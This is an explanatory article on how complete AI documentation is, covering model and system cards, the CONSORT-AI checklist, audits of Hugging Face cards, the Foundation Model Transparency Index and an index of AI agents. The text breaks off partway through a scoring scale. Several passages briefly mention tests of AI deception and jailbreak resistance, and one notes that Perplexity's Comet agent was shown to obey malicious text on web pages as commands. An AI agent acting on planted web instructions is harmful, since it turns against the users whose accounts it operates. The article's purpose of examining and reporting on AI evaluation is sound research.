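# How complete AI documentation is, and what selective disclosure hides

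## What the documents are and how their completeness is measured

AI documentation consists of published records in which the people who build or test an AI system describe what it is for, how they made it, how it performed and what risks they found. Companies publish them when they release a model, and medical researchers publish them as trial reports in journals. Regulators, customers, doctors and independent researchers mostly cannot repeat the tests, so they judge the system from these records.

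Completeness is the share of applicable checklist items that a document reports. An auditor can measure it using only the document and the checklist. Selective disclosure means publishing only some of what one knows, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. It is harder to establish because the auditor also has to find out what the authors knew.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short structured document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its uses, training, evaluation and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google at the time, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They intended a card to be one or two pages long, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

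"Model Cards for Model Reporting" was prompted by concern that errors in commercial models kept coming to light only after people had started using the products. It proposes breaking test results down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. The paper's sample card covers a smile detector. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The expected readers were developers choosing between models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

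The template gives developers considerable discretion over what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not want the section on model details to force developers to reveal trade secrets. One of their two sample cards, for a classifier of toxic comments, lists its training data as proprietary. The template also predates today's general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. A developer could fill in all nine sections without reporting any test of whether the model helps people build weapons.

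System cards cover more of that ground. A system card is a longer report, usually from a leading AI company, on the safety testing and safeguards of a released model or product. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product, not just in the model. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users such things as how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for technical safety reports on new models. Microsoft publishes comparable material as "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly keeps the name "model card", so a document's title does not reliably show what it contains. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, warn that the lack of a standard structure will confuse organisations trying to compare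 products.

These documents have grown far beyond two pages. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to page 210. The card covers seven areas, including cyberattack capabilities, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and the model's possible welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, so the evidence is largely first-party, though outside evaluators contributed some results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two models, is instead split into separate web pages with headings such as "Jailbreaks", "Hallucinations" and "Blocker Deception".

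Researchers and policymakers use these reports to inspect the evidence behind a launch, but *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found them hard to compare. Companies often test different things, and even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

Lawmakers also rely on the cards. California's law on the most compute-intensive models, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, which they can do inside a system card or model card. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far third-party evaluators were involved.

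### Reporting guidelines for clinical trials

Medicine, by contrast, agreed on the checklist first. A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what a study report must state. The best known, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), covers randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. It was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The current version has 30 items. Authors must give, for example, the trial's registration number, the method of randomisation, the number of participants in each analysis and all harms in each group. Trial authors use the list when writing, and editors, peer reviewers, clinicians and patients can use it to check a report. Many journals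 endorse CONSORT, which means that they recommend it; a mandate would require it, with or without enforcement.

CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items for trials in which the treatment or test involves AI. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, describe how they arrived at them. They began with 29 candidates and put them to a two-round survey of experts, which 103 people answered in the first round. At a meeting, 31 of those people then voted on each item, with 80% support needed to include it. Three of the results give the flavour:

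- Item 5(i): "State which version of the AI algorithm was used".
- Item 5(iii): "Describe how poor quality or unavailable input data were assessed and ...".
- Item 19 covers the analysis of the system's errors, and ends: "If no such analysis was planned or done, justify why not".

Item 5(iii) nearly failed, with 77% support for its first wording, but received 97% after the group rewrote it. The items numbered 5 cover the AI system and its use, details that journal editors told the group were often missing from the manuscripts they received. Item 19 reflects the concern that an AI system can make errors people do not foresee, and that a hospital network can deploy it widely before anyone notices them.

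CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of CONSORT, which Hopewell and colleagues say nobody should now use. They recommend continuing to use the existing extensions until they can align them with the 2025 checklist. For now, the item numbers do not match. Item 19 covered harms in 2010, but in 2025 it covers access to the randomisation sequence, and harms have moved to items 15 and 27. An auditor therefore has to state which edition of each checklist the coders used.

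### From document to score

The result of a completeness audit depends on the checklist used. A document can do well against the 2018 model card template and badly against a list of safety tests. Some auditors use an existing guideline, while others write their own. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiles 43 ethical requirements from guidelines, documentation templates, earlier studies and real model cards, and records which of these sources contained each one.

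Next the auditors decide when an item counts as reported. Item 5(i) covers the version used, and in their explanation of it Liu and colleagues also want authors to say whether earlier studies used the same version and whether the version changed during the trial. Coders who accept a version number alone will pass many reports that stricter coders would mark as partial. Items that combine several requirements are also hard to code. The first requirement on Puhlfürß and colleagues' list covers the quality of training and evaluation data, process and results, and a single 1 or 0 cannot show which of these a card explained.

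Two people should then code each document without seeing one another's answers, so that the auditors can check whether the rules produce the same result in different hands. The percentage of matching answers is an obvious measure, but it flatters the coders when most answers are alike. Two people who each answer "reported" nine times in ten will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

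κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each judge the same 100 items. They agree on "reported" 80 times and on "not reported" 6 times, and their 14 disagreements split evenly. Each coder therefore answers "reported" 87 times, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.87² + 0.13², or about 0.77, and kappa is only 0.38 despite 86% raw agreement. If they had agreed on 43 items of each kind, raw agreement would still be 86%, but pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.72. Readers therefore need both raw agreement and kappa. Where coders use a graded scale such as full, partial and absent, a weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between full and partial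 less than one between full and absent.

When agreement is poor, the auditors usually clarify the rule and code again, then settle any remaining disputes by discussion or by asking a third person. Double coding takes more work, and not everyone does it. In Puhlfürß and colleagues' study, one author did most of the work in each round while a second reviewed the clarity of the codes, so the result depends more on one person's reading. They did recheck which guidelines to include, and ended up including two papers they had first excluded. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two coders can misread a document in the same way.

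The last step is to calculate a score, and the same report can get different scores depending on how partial reporting is counted. Suppose a trial report covers 8 of the 14 CONSORT-AI items fully, 4 partly and 2 not at all. It scores 57% (8 out of 14) if only full reporting counts, 71% (10 out of 14) if partial reporting gets half credit, and 86% (12 out of 14) if any mention counts.

Weighting moves the score again. The table shows the same report with equal weights, and then with triple weight on two items.

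| Scoring rule | Equal weights | Triple weight on the 2 missing items | Triple weight on 2 fully reported items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only full reporting counts | 57% | 44% | 67% |
| Half credit for partial reporting | 71% | 56% | 78% |
| Any mention counts | 86% | 67% | 89% |

When every item counts equally, a topic's weight depends on how many items the checklist's drafters gave it. Six of the 14 CONSORT-AI items fall under the heading of the intervention, and only one concerns the analysis of errors. A report therefore gets as much credit for indicating in its title or abstract that the trial involved AI as for describing the system's mistakes. Liu and colleagues merged two candidate items into item 19, which covers errors, and split the item on inclusion criteria in two "for clarity", so an unweighted score counts inclusion criteria twice and errors once. The score also depends on how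 many items apply. If one of the two missing items does not apply to the trial, the strict score rises from 57% to 62%, because the coders divide by 13 instead of 14.

### Silence, absence and adequacy

When coders enter a zero, they may mean either that they found no information or that the authors confirmed they had not done the thing in question. If a trial report contains nothing about error analysis, the researchers may have skipped the analysis, or done it and left it out. An auditor who records "not done" is therefore making a claim about the researchers' conduct that the report doesn't support. "No information found" is the safer code, but its reliability depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched. For example, Anthropic refers readers of its system card to a separate risk report for part of its reasoning on alignment risk, so an auditor who opens only the card will miss published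 material.

Guideline authors try to reduce the ambiguity by asking for explicit negatives, as in item 19 of CONSORT-AI. Hopewell and colleagues encourage trial authors to acknowledge anything they did not do. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers who could not determine a model's risks to note that they had considered them and that the risks remained unknown. The Californian law, in AGORA's copy, lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A careful coding sheet would code redacted passages separately, since the reader knows that the information exists and that the developer has withheld it.

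Researchers who state that they did no error analysis, and explain why, fully satisfy item 19, while those who did the analysis but left it out of the paper get no credit. The first group's report is better, but their system may be less safe.

All audits of this kind share that limit, because they record whether something was reported, not whether it was adequate or true. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT 2025 "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". A weak trial with a frank write-up can score 100%. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of model cards depends on the integrity of the people who write them. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not, and wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside them.

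A checklist cannot settle whether a developer was right to set a result aside. Anthropic's card, for example, describes a test of whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated targets instead of people. A coder would mark both the test and its result as reported, but a reader would have to examine the test itself to judge Anthropic's decision.

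## Large-scale counts of what public model cards contain

Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models, hosts far more model cards than anyone could read. Researchers who want an overview therefore use software to search the cards for particular sections or words. They can cover tens of thousands of cards this way, but they learn little beyond whether each card mentions a topic.

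### Hugging Face in 2022

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the models on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 74,970 model repositories, the folders in which developers keep a model's files, 32,111 included a card. That is 42.8%, although the paper's main text gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

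Liang and colleagues sorted the cards' sections by topic, using keywords in the headings and text. For example, a mention of CO2 marked a section as covering environmental impact. The table shows the share of cards in which they found each kind of section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
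| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most model cards described how the model was trained, but fewer than one in five had a section on its limitations. Cards for the most popular models were longer, averaging 521 words compared with 191 across all cards, but most of them also lacked a limitations section.

Liang and colleagues also found that the gap was widening. Adjusted for model type, the share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section was falling by almost 0.3 points. They interpreted this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. But the number of repositories was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may have come more from newcomers writing sparse cards than from established developers changing their habits.

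Liang and colleagues also used software to sort sentences from four kinds of section by theme. About 30% of the limitations sections discussed problems with the data, such as bias or narrow coverage, and 27% discussed the model itself. Disclaimers, such as a warning not to use a model for medical diagnosis, appeared in 12% of limitations sections overall but in 89% of those for the top 100 models. So some of the extra material in the popular models' cards served to shift responsibility to the user. In the evaluation sections, developers tended to give one overall score for a whole test set rather than the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

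### An experiment on whether cards attract users

Popular models had better cards, which could be because good cards attract users or because successful developers have more time to write them. If good cards do attract users, developers have a commercial reason to document their models.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes of work. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7, 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. The control group was 92 similar models whose documentation they didn't change. Comparing the changes in the two groups should cancel out anything that affected both, such as a general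 rise in traffic.

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. In the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving, which fell in the follow-up period, may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the second batch was published only a week later, so its follow-up period also included Thanksgiving. This is weak evidence that cards increase downloads, because the first batch was larger and showed no effect, while the second contained just 16 models.

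The experiment shows that a basic card takes little time to write, at least for someone who knows the field. But nobody can run a new safety evaluation in 40 minutes, so a developer who hasn't already tested the model must either do the tests or leave that section empty.

### The most downloaded open-weight models in 2026

By January 2026, nearly every popular model on the site had a card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 425 (85.0%) stated a licence and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

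The 42.8% figure from 2022 covers every repository, including abandoned experiments, while the 99.6% figure from 2026 covers only the most popular models, so the rise doesn't show a trend. Most popular models already had cards in 2022, as the share of downloads going to models with cards shows.

The share of models with a use policy depends on where one looks for the policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would have raised the share to about 40%. The stricter rule makes sense for measuring what users will see when they download a model. Chae and colleagues also doubt that a developer could enforce a list of forbidden uses unless the licence included it. Most of the 500 models (61.4%) come with a permissive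 open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights and leaves little room for a separate list of this kind.

Chae and colleagues also checked whether more popular models had more thorough documentation, which they measured by counting governance-related keywords in each card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity predicted thoroughness much better. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while Qwen's contained few. These results are compatible with the 2022 finding that popular models had fuller cards, because Liang and colleagues compared the top models with the whole site, while the later sample included only popular models, and the two teams measured different things. Still, Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand is not driving documentation, and the mixed results of the download experiment give little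 reason to disagree.

### Upstream models and safety tuning

Chae and colleagues are most concerned about the "hidden heritage" of open-weight models. Developers often use an older model to help build a new one. They may have the older model write training examples or grade the new model's responses, or they may train the new model to reproduce the older one's answers (distillation) or preferences. In each case, the new model can pick up the older one's habits, including what it refuses to do and what it fails to recognise as dangerous. According to Chae and colleagues, developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard form.

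Suppose a small company trains a customer-service model on answers generated by a larger company's chatbot. The new model refuses most harmful requests, but the refusals may be a by-product of the copied answers, and nobody may have checked whether they hold up when users rephrase a request. If the model card lists only size, licence and benchmark scores, a business that adopts the model cannot learn this from the card and may assume that the developer trained and tested the model to refuse.

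Cards are similarly vague about safety tuning, the further training developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Chae and colleagues propose a template in which developers would state which kinds of tuning they used, whether people or another AI model supplied the feedback, and how much of the AI's feedback a person checked. Developers would also report whether they repeated their safety tests after each major change. This matters because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and its safety properties may not survive retraining. A developer who modifies a model and copies over the original card could be passing on test results that no longer apply.

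Many cards currently give only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". A reader can't do much with that warning without the test method, the failures observed or the conditions in which safeguards fail. Chae and colleagues describe what kinds of information are missing but do not report how many of the 500 cards lack each one.

Their template runs to several pages and consists largely of tick boxes. They acknowledge research suggesting that mandatory disclosures can be burdensome and crowd out more useful information, but reply that readers of model cards are technically skilled, unlike the consumers who skip over privacy notices. They also accept that developers might fill in the template selectively, and suggest third-party audits and checks by the hosting platforms. A ticked box for "red-team testing conducted" would be easy to count, but it would record only the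 developer's claim that the testing took place.

### How keyword counts go wrong

For each of 12 risk categories from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology risk framework, Chae and colleagues also counted how many of the 500 models had documentation containing at least one keyword from that category. Information security had the most, with 288 models, followed by CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) information or capabilities, with 256. Taken at face value, the CBRN count means that about half of the most popular open-weight models come with some discussion of weapons of mass destruction.

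The keyword list suggests a duller explanation. The CBRN category includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the information security category includes "capabilities". A developer who boasts of a model's "strong coding capabilities" has therefore mentioned both risks. No other category contains the word, and these two came out on top. Other entries have the same weakness:

- "Environment" counts towards environmental impacts, though developers often use it for the software set-up that a model needs.
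- "Synthetic" counts towards obscene or abusive content, though in a model card it usually describes training data.
- Words beginning with "biolog" count towards CBRN, so a model for classifying biology papers qualifies.

Even when a keyword refers to the right subject, the sentence containing it may give no information. "We have not evaluated this model for bias" counts as a mention of bias, just as a page of results does. The 75.2% figure for safety-specific fields has a related weakness, because Chae and colleagues do not specify what a card needed to qualify.

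The 2022 count is also inflated, in this case by automated text. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appeared to be standard text from automated tools that build a model and write part of its card. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total, in which a developer may have written about the subject without such a template. The automated sections can still be useful because they contain an emissions figure, but they reflect the tools' default settings and are not evidence of how much the developers cared.

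Keyword methods can also miss material. Liang and colleagues removed tables, code, links and images before they searched the text, so they would have missed an evaluation table under an uninformative heading. This may be one reason they found results in only 27% of the evaluation sections. They support their method by noting that the keywords assigned 89.5% of all sections to a category, but this doesn't show that the categories were correct. Someone would have to read a sample of the cards and compare the answers to check that.

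### Coding for depth, by hand and by machine

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and rated each of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, but often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's inner workings or decisions.

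The figure for evaluation metrics is far above both the 15.4% that Liang and colleagues found and the 47% for their top 100. Developers may have improved in the three years between the two studies. But we can't tell from the two studies how much practice changed, because Mamirov and colleagues chose their cards to span different types and sizes of model, not as a random sample of the site, and they judged content by different rules.

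Their work also helps explain why automated searches work poorly. The cards and other documents they analysed contained 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Software that looks for a fixed set of headings will miss many of these, and adding more keywords will bring in more irrelevant text.

Mamirov and colleagues then tried to automate judging how thoroughly documentation covers a topic. Their system takes one model and one topic at a time, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It searches the web for relevant model cards, technical reports and blog posts, and three language models each rate the topic as detailed, mentioned or absent in that material. The system uses the majority rating. Covering 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft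 and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

These scores may be unreliable for several reasons. The text describes a framework of 23 subsections, but the framework table lists 36, so it is unclear which list produced the results. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings, and three language models may agree because they make the same mistakes. "Absent" may simply mean that the search missed an existing document.

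The weights also affect which gaps look largest. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the total score to safety evaluation and critical risks because of their importance for safety and governance. They report the largest gaps as points lost across all 50 models: 148 for tests of deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 for child safety. Each of these topics is worth 4 points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. Red-teaming results are worth only 1 point per model, so the most they could lose there is 50, which would not rank near the top even if no developer published any results. As shares of the maximum, the three largest losses are 74%, 62% and 58%. If the ratings are sound, these percentages are a better guide to how much is missing than the point totals.

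### Child safety in image and video generators

People can answer a narrow enough question by reading the cards themselves. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, looked for evidence that developers had tested whether their systems could produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They chose 14 widely used image and video generators from public leaderboards and read the model or system cards they could find.

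Nine of the 14 models had a card. Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma had none. Only the cards for OpenAI's video generators Sora and Sora 2 reported evaluations concerning children and CSAM. The card for DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, covered sexually explicit content in general. The other six cards, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, reported no evaluation in any of the three categories Kale and colleagues checked.

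Kale and colleagues warn that a missing evaluation does not mean missing safeguards. Developers in this field also have unusual reasons for silence. In the United States it is illegal to generate such material even to test a system, so some developers test substitute concepts and others avoid the subject. A card that disclosed weaknesses could also show offenders which models are poorly protected. But OpenAI faces the same constraints as its competitors and still published something. Neither the law nor the security concern explains why a developer would publish no card at all.

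The tools that detect abuse images have been even less well documented. Many platforms use classifiers to estimate whether a new image is likely to be CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the lack of cards for these tools partly to a lack of competition. It argues that developers of general-purpose models had to document them to win users, while the few suppliers of child-safety tools faced no such pressure. The claim about child-safety suppliers is more convincing than the one about general-purpose developers, because popularity had little to do with documentation among the 500 open-weight models.

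On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first for any classifier of this kind. ROOST, which makes free online-safety tools, is not a neutral judge because it is a launch partner for the classifier. The card contains unflattering detail that the large counts rarely capture. OpenAI gives results by age, race and sex, acknowledges that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and states that it has not tested the classifier on video.

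The most serious finding is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). A single detection rate for all children would have hidden this gap. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

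OpenAI also explains in the card why precision, the share of flagged images that are CSAM, can differ greatly between testing and practice. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it makes 900 correct flags and 1 wrong one, so its precision is 99.9%. On a platform where 10 in every million uploads are abuse images, it makes 9 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones per million uploads, so its precision is below 1%. A platform that knew only the test result could badly underestimate how many human reviewers it needed.

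Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the original model card proposal, and Camille François, who works at ROOST, helped write the article. Rodriguez and colleagues think that companies withhold such figures partly for fear of criticism or legal liability. They want OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and show improvement, but they point out that developers of rival classifiers have published no cards, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers do better or worse. For now, OpenAI can be criticized for a disparity that its competitors may share.

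## Expert-scored indices of AI developers

To compare developers fairly, researchers have to ask them all the same questions and judge whether the answers are specific enough to be useful. This takes experts weeks, so expert-scored indices cover far fewer models than keyword searches do. But experts can distinguish a test result from a sentence that only mentions the subject.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

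Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build products. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point:

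- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it reports incidents.

For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report answering every indicator. That was 30%, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers used public sources to write the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. The remaining ten did not take part. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

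Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. If both awarded points at about the same rate, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.75, which is good agreement. The companies then saw their draft scores and could dispute them or disclose more. This raised the average by almost 10 points, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 19. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into responding to the index.

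The researchers had more trouble finding information than agreeing on how to score it. For the six companies that wrote no report, they also ran an AI search agent. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on 8. A company can therefore score zero on an indicator because nobody found the right page. A company can also earn a point without publishing the figure. For example, one that trains its model on rented computers can earn the point for energy use by explaining that it lacks the data and naming the supplier that has it.

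### What companies left out in 2025

The average score was 40.69 (40 in the paper's abstract). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Seven companies, including Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31), scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

| Topic | Average share of points earned |
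|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Impact, including who uses the model | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

Companies were most open about the rules they set for their customers and least open about their own data. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their model could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated its risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have a commercial reason to publish more about capabilities than risks, because good capability results attract customers while a published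 risk can help someone sue.

Even the capability results are hard to interpret, because none of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can disclose upstream information if they want to. That is true in a sense, but IBM has less to lose by disclosing it than some of the others. It puts the total cost of the model it documented at $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want assurances about where training data came from. A company competing to build the most capable model has more reason to hide its methods.

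### How much of the decline is real

The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 result and noted that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated the finding. No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026, so there is no newer score to show whether the fall continued.

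A change of method contributed a lot to the earlier rise. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, and the companies used these to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The indicators also changed in 2025, when 9 stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

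The set of companies also changed. The index covered four for the first time, and they averaged only 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49. The published scores allow a fairer comparison:

| Companies compared | Change in average, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | −17 points |
| The nine scored in both years | −5 to −6 points |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | −1 to −2 points |

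The last two rows are ranges because Stanford CRFM says only that AI21 Labs' score fell by less than 10 points. The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports written by the researchers score about half as much on average as those written by companies, partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders can't find.

Most of the 17-point fall came from changes in which companies were scored and who wrote the reports. The average score of the seven companies changed little, but some individual scores changed a lot. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Five of the seven scored lower than before, though stricter indicators could explain the smaller losses.

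The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before:

- AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), along with the computing power, energy and emissions involved. It disclosed none of these for its 2025 model.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but no longer did.
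- Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.
- OpenAI had described in GPT-4's system card how it detected and punished misuse. The card for its later model o3 contained much less on the subject.

In each case the company withheld the information for a newer model without retracting what it had published about the old one. Wan and colleagues also list Mistral, which lost the point for open weights because its flagship was now a closed model, a change of product more than of candour. These examples are not a full count of withdrawals and new disclosures, so they cannot show that the industry as a whole became more secretive.

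The average score of the six companies included in all three editions rose from about 36 points in 2023 to about 43 in 2025, even though the indicators became stricter. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

### Safety information about AI agents

Customers increasingly use agents, products in which a model plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its model, so developers can miss dangerous behaviour if they test only the model.

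Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. They chose 12 chat products, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms for automating office work. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields, including its developer, its tools, how a user can stop it and how the developer tested its safety. They used only public information and gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. Developers sent substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

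The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Developers published much less about safety, evaluation and social impact than about other aspects of their products. In those three areas, 135 of the 240 fields (56%) were empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%).

Office platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety fields empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in just one.

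Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They give the number as two in one case study but name all four in the main results. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

These figures partly reflect the researchers' strict rule of crediting only material about the agent. A company that built its product on an OpenAI model got no credit for OpenAI's tests of that model. The rule makes sense because the company may have given the model access to email, customer records or payments. But an empty field does not mean that nobody tested any part of the system. The researchers also recorded "none found" separately from confirmed absence.

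Perplexity's Comet browser shows why the missing information matters. It had the highest level of autonomy in the index and gave users little chance to intervene once it started a task. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it and no third-party testing. Security researchers had shown that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command. Someone deciding whether to let Comet use their accounts would have learned more from those researchers than from Perplexity's documentation.

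Sometimes a developer mentions a test without giving enough information to judge it. HubSpot disclosed that an outside security firm had tried to break into its Breeze system, but published neither the method nor the results.

### Scoring social impact reports for detail

A graded scale can separate a mention like HubSpot's from a full account. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used one to score reports on seven topics. These included bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The scale ran from 0 to 3:

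- 0: no evaluation reported
- 1: a vague mention, such as "We check for X"
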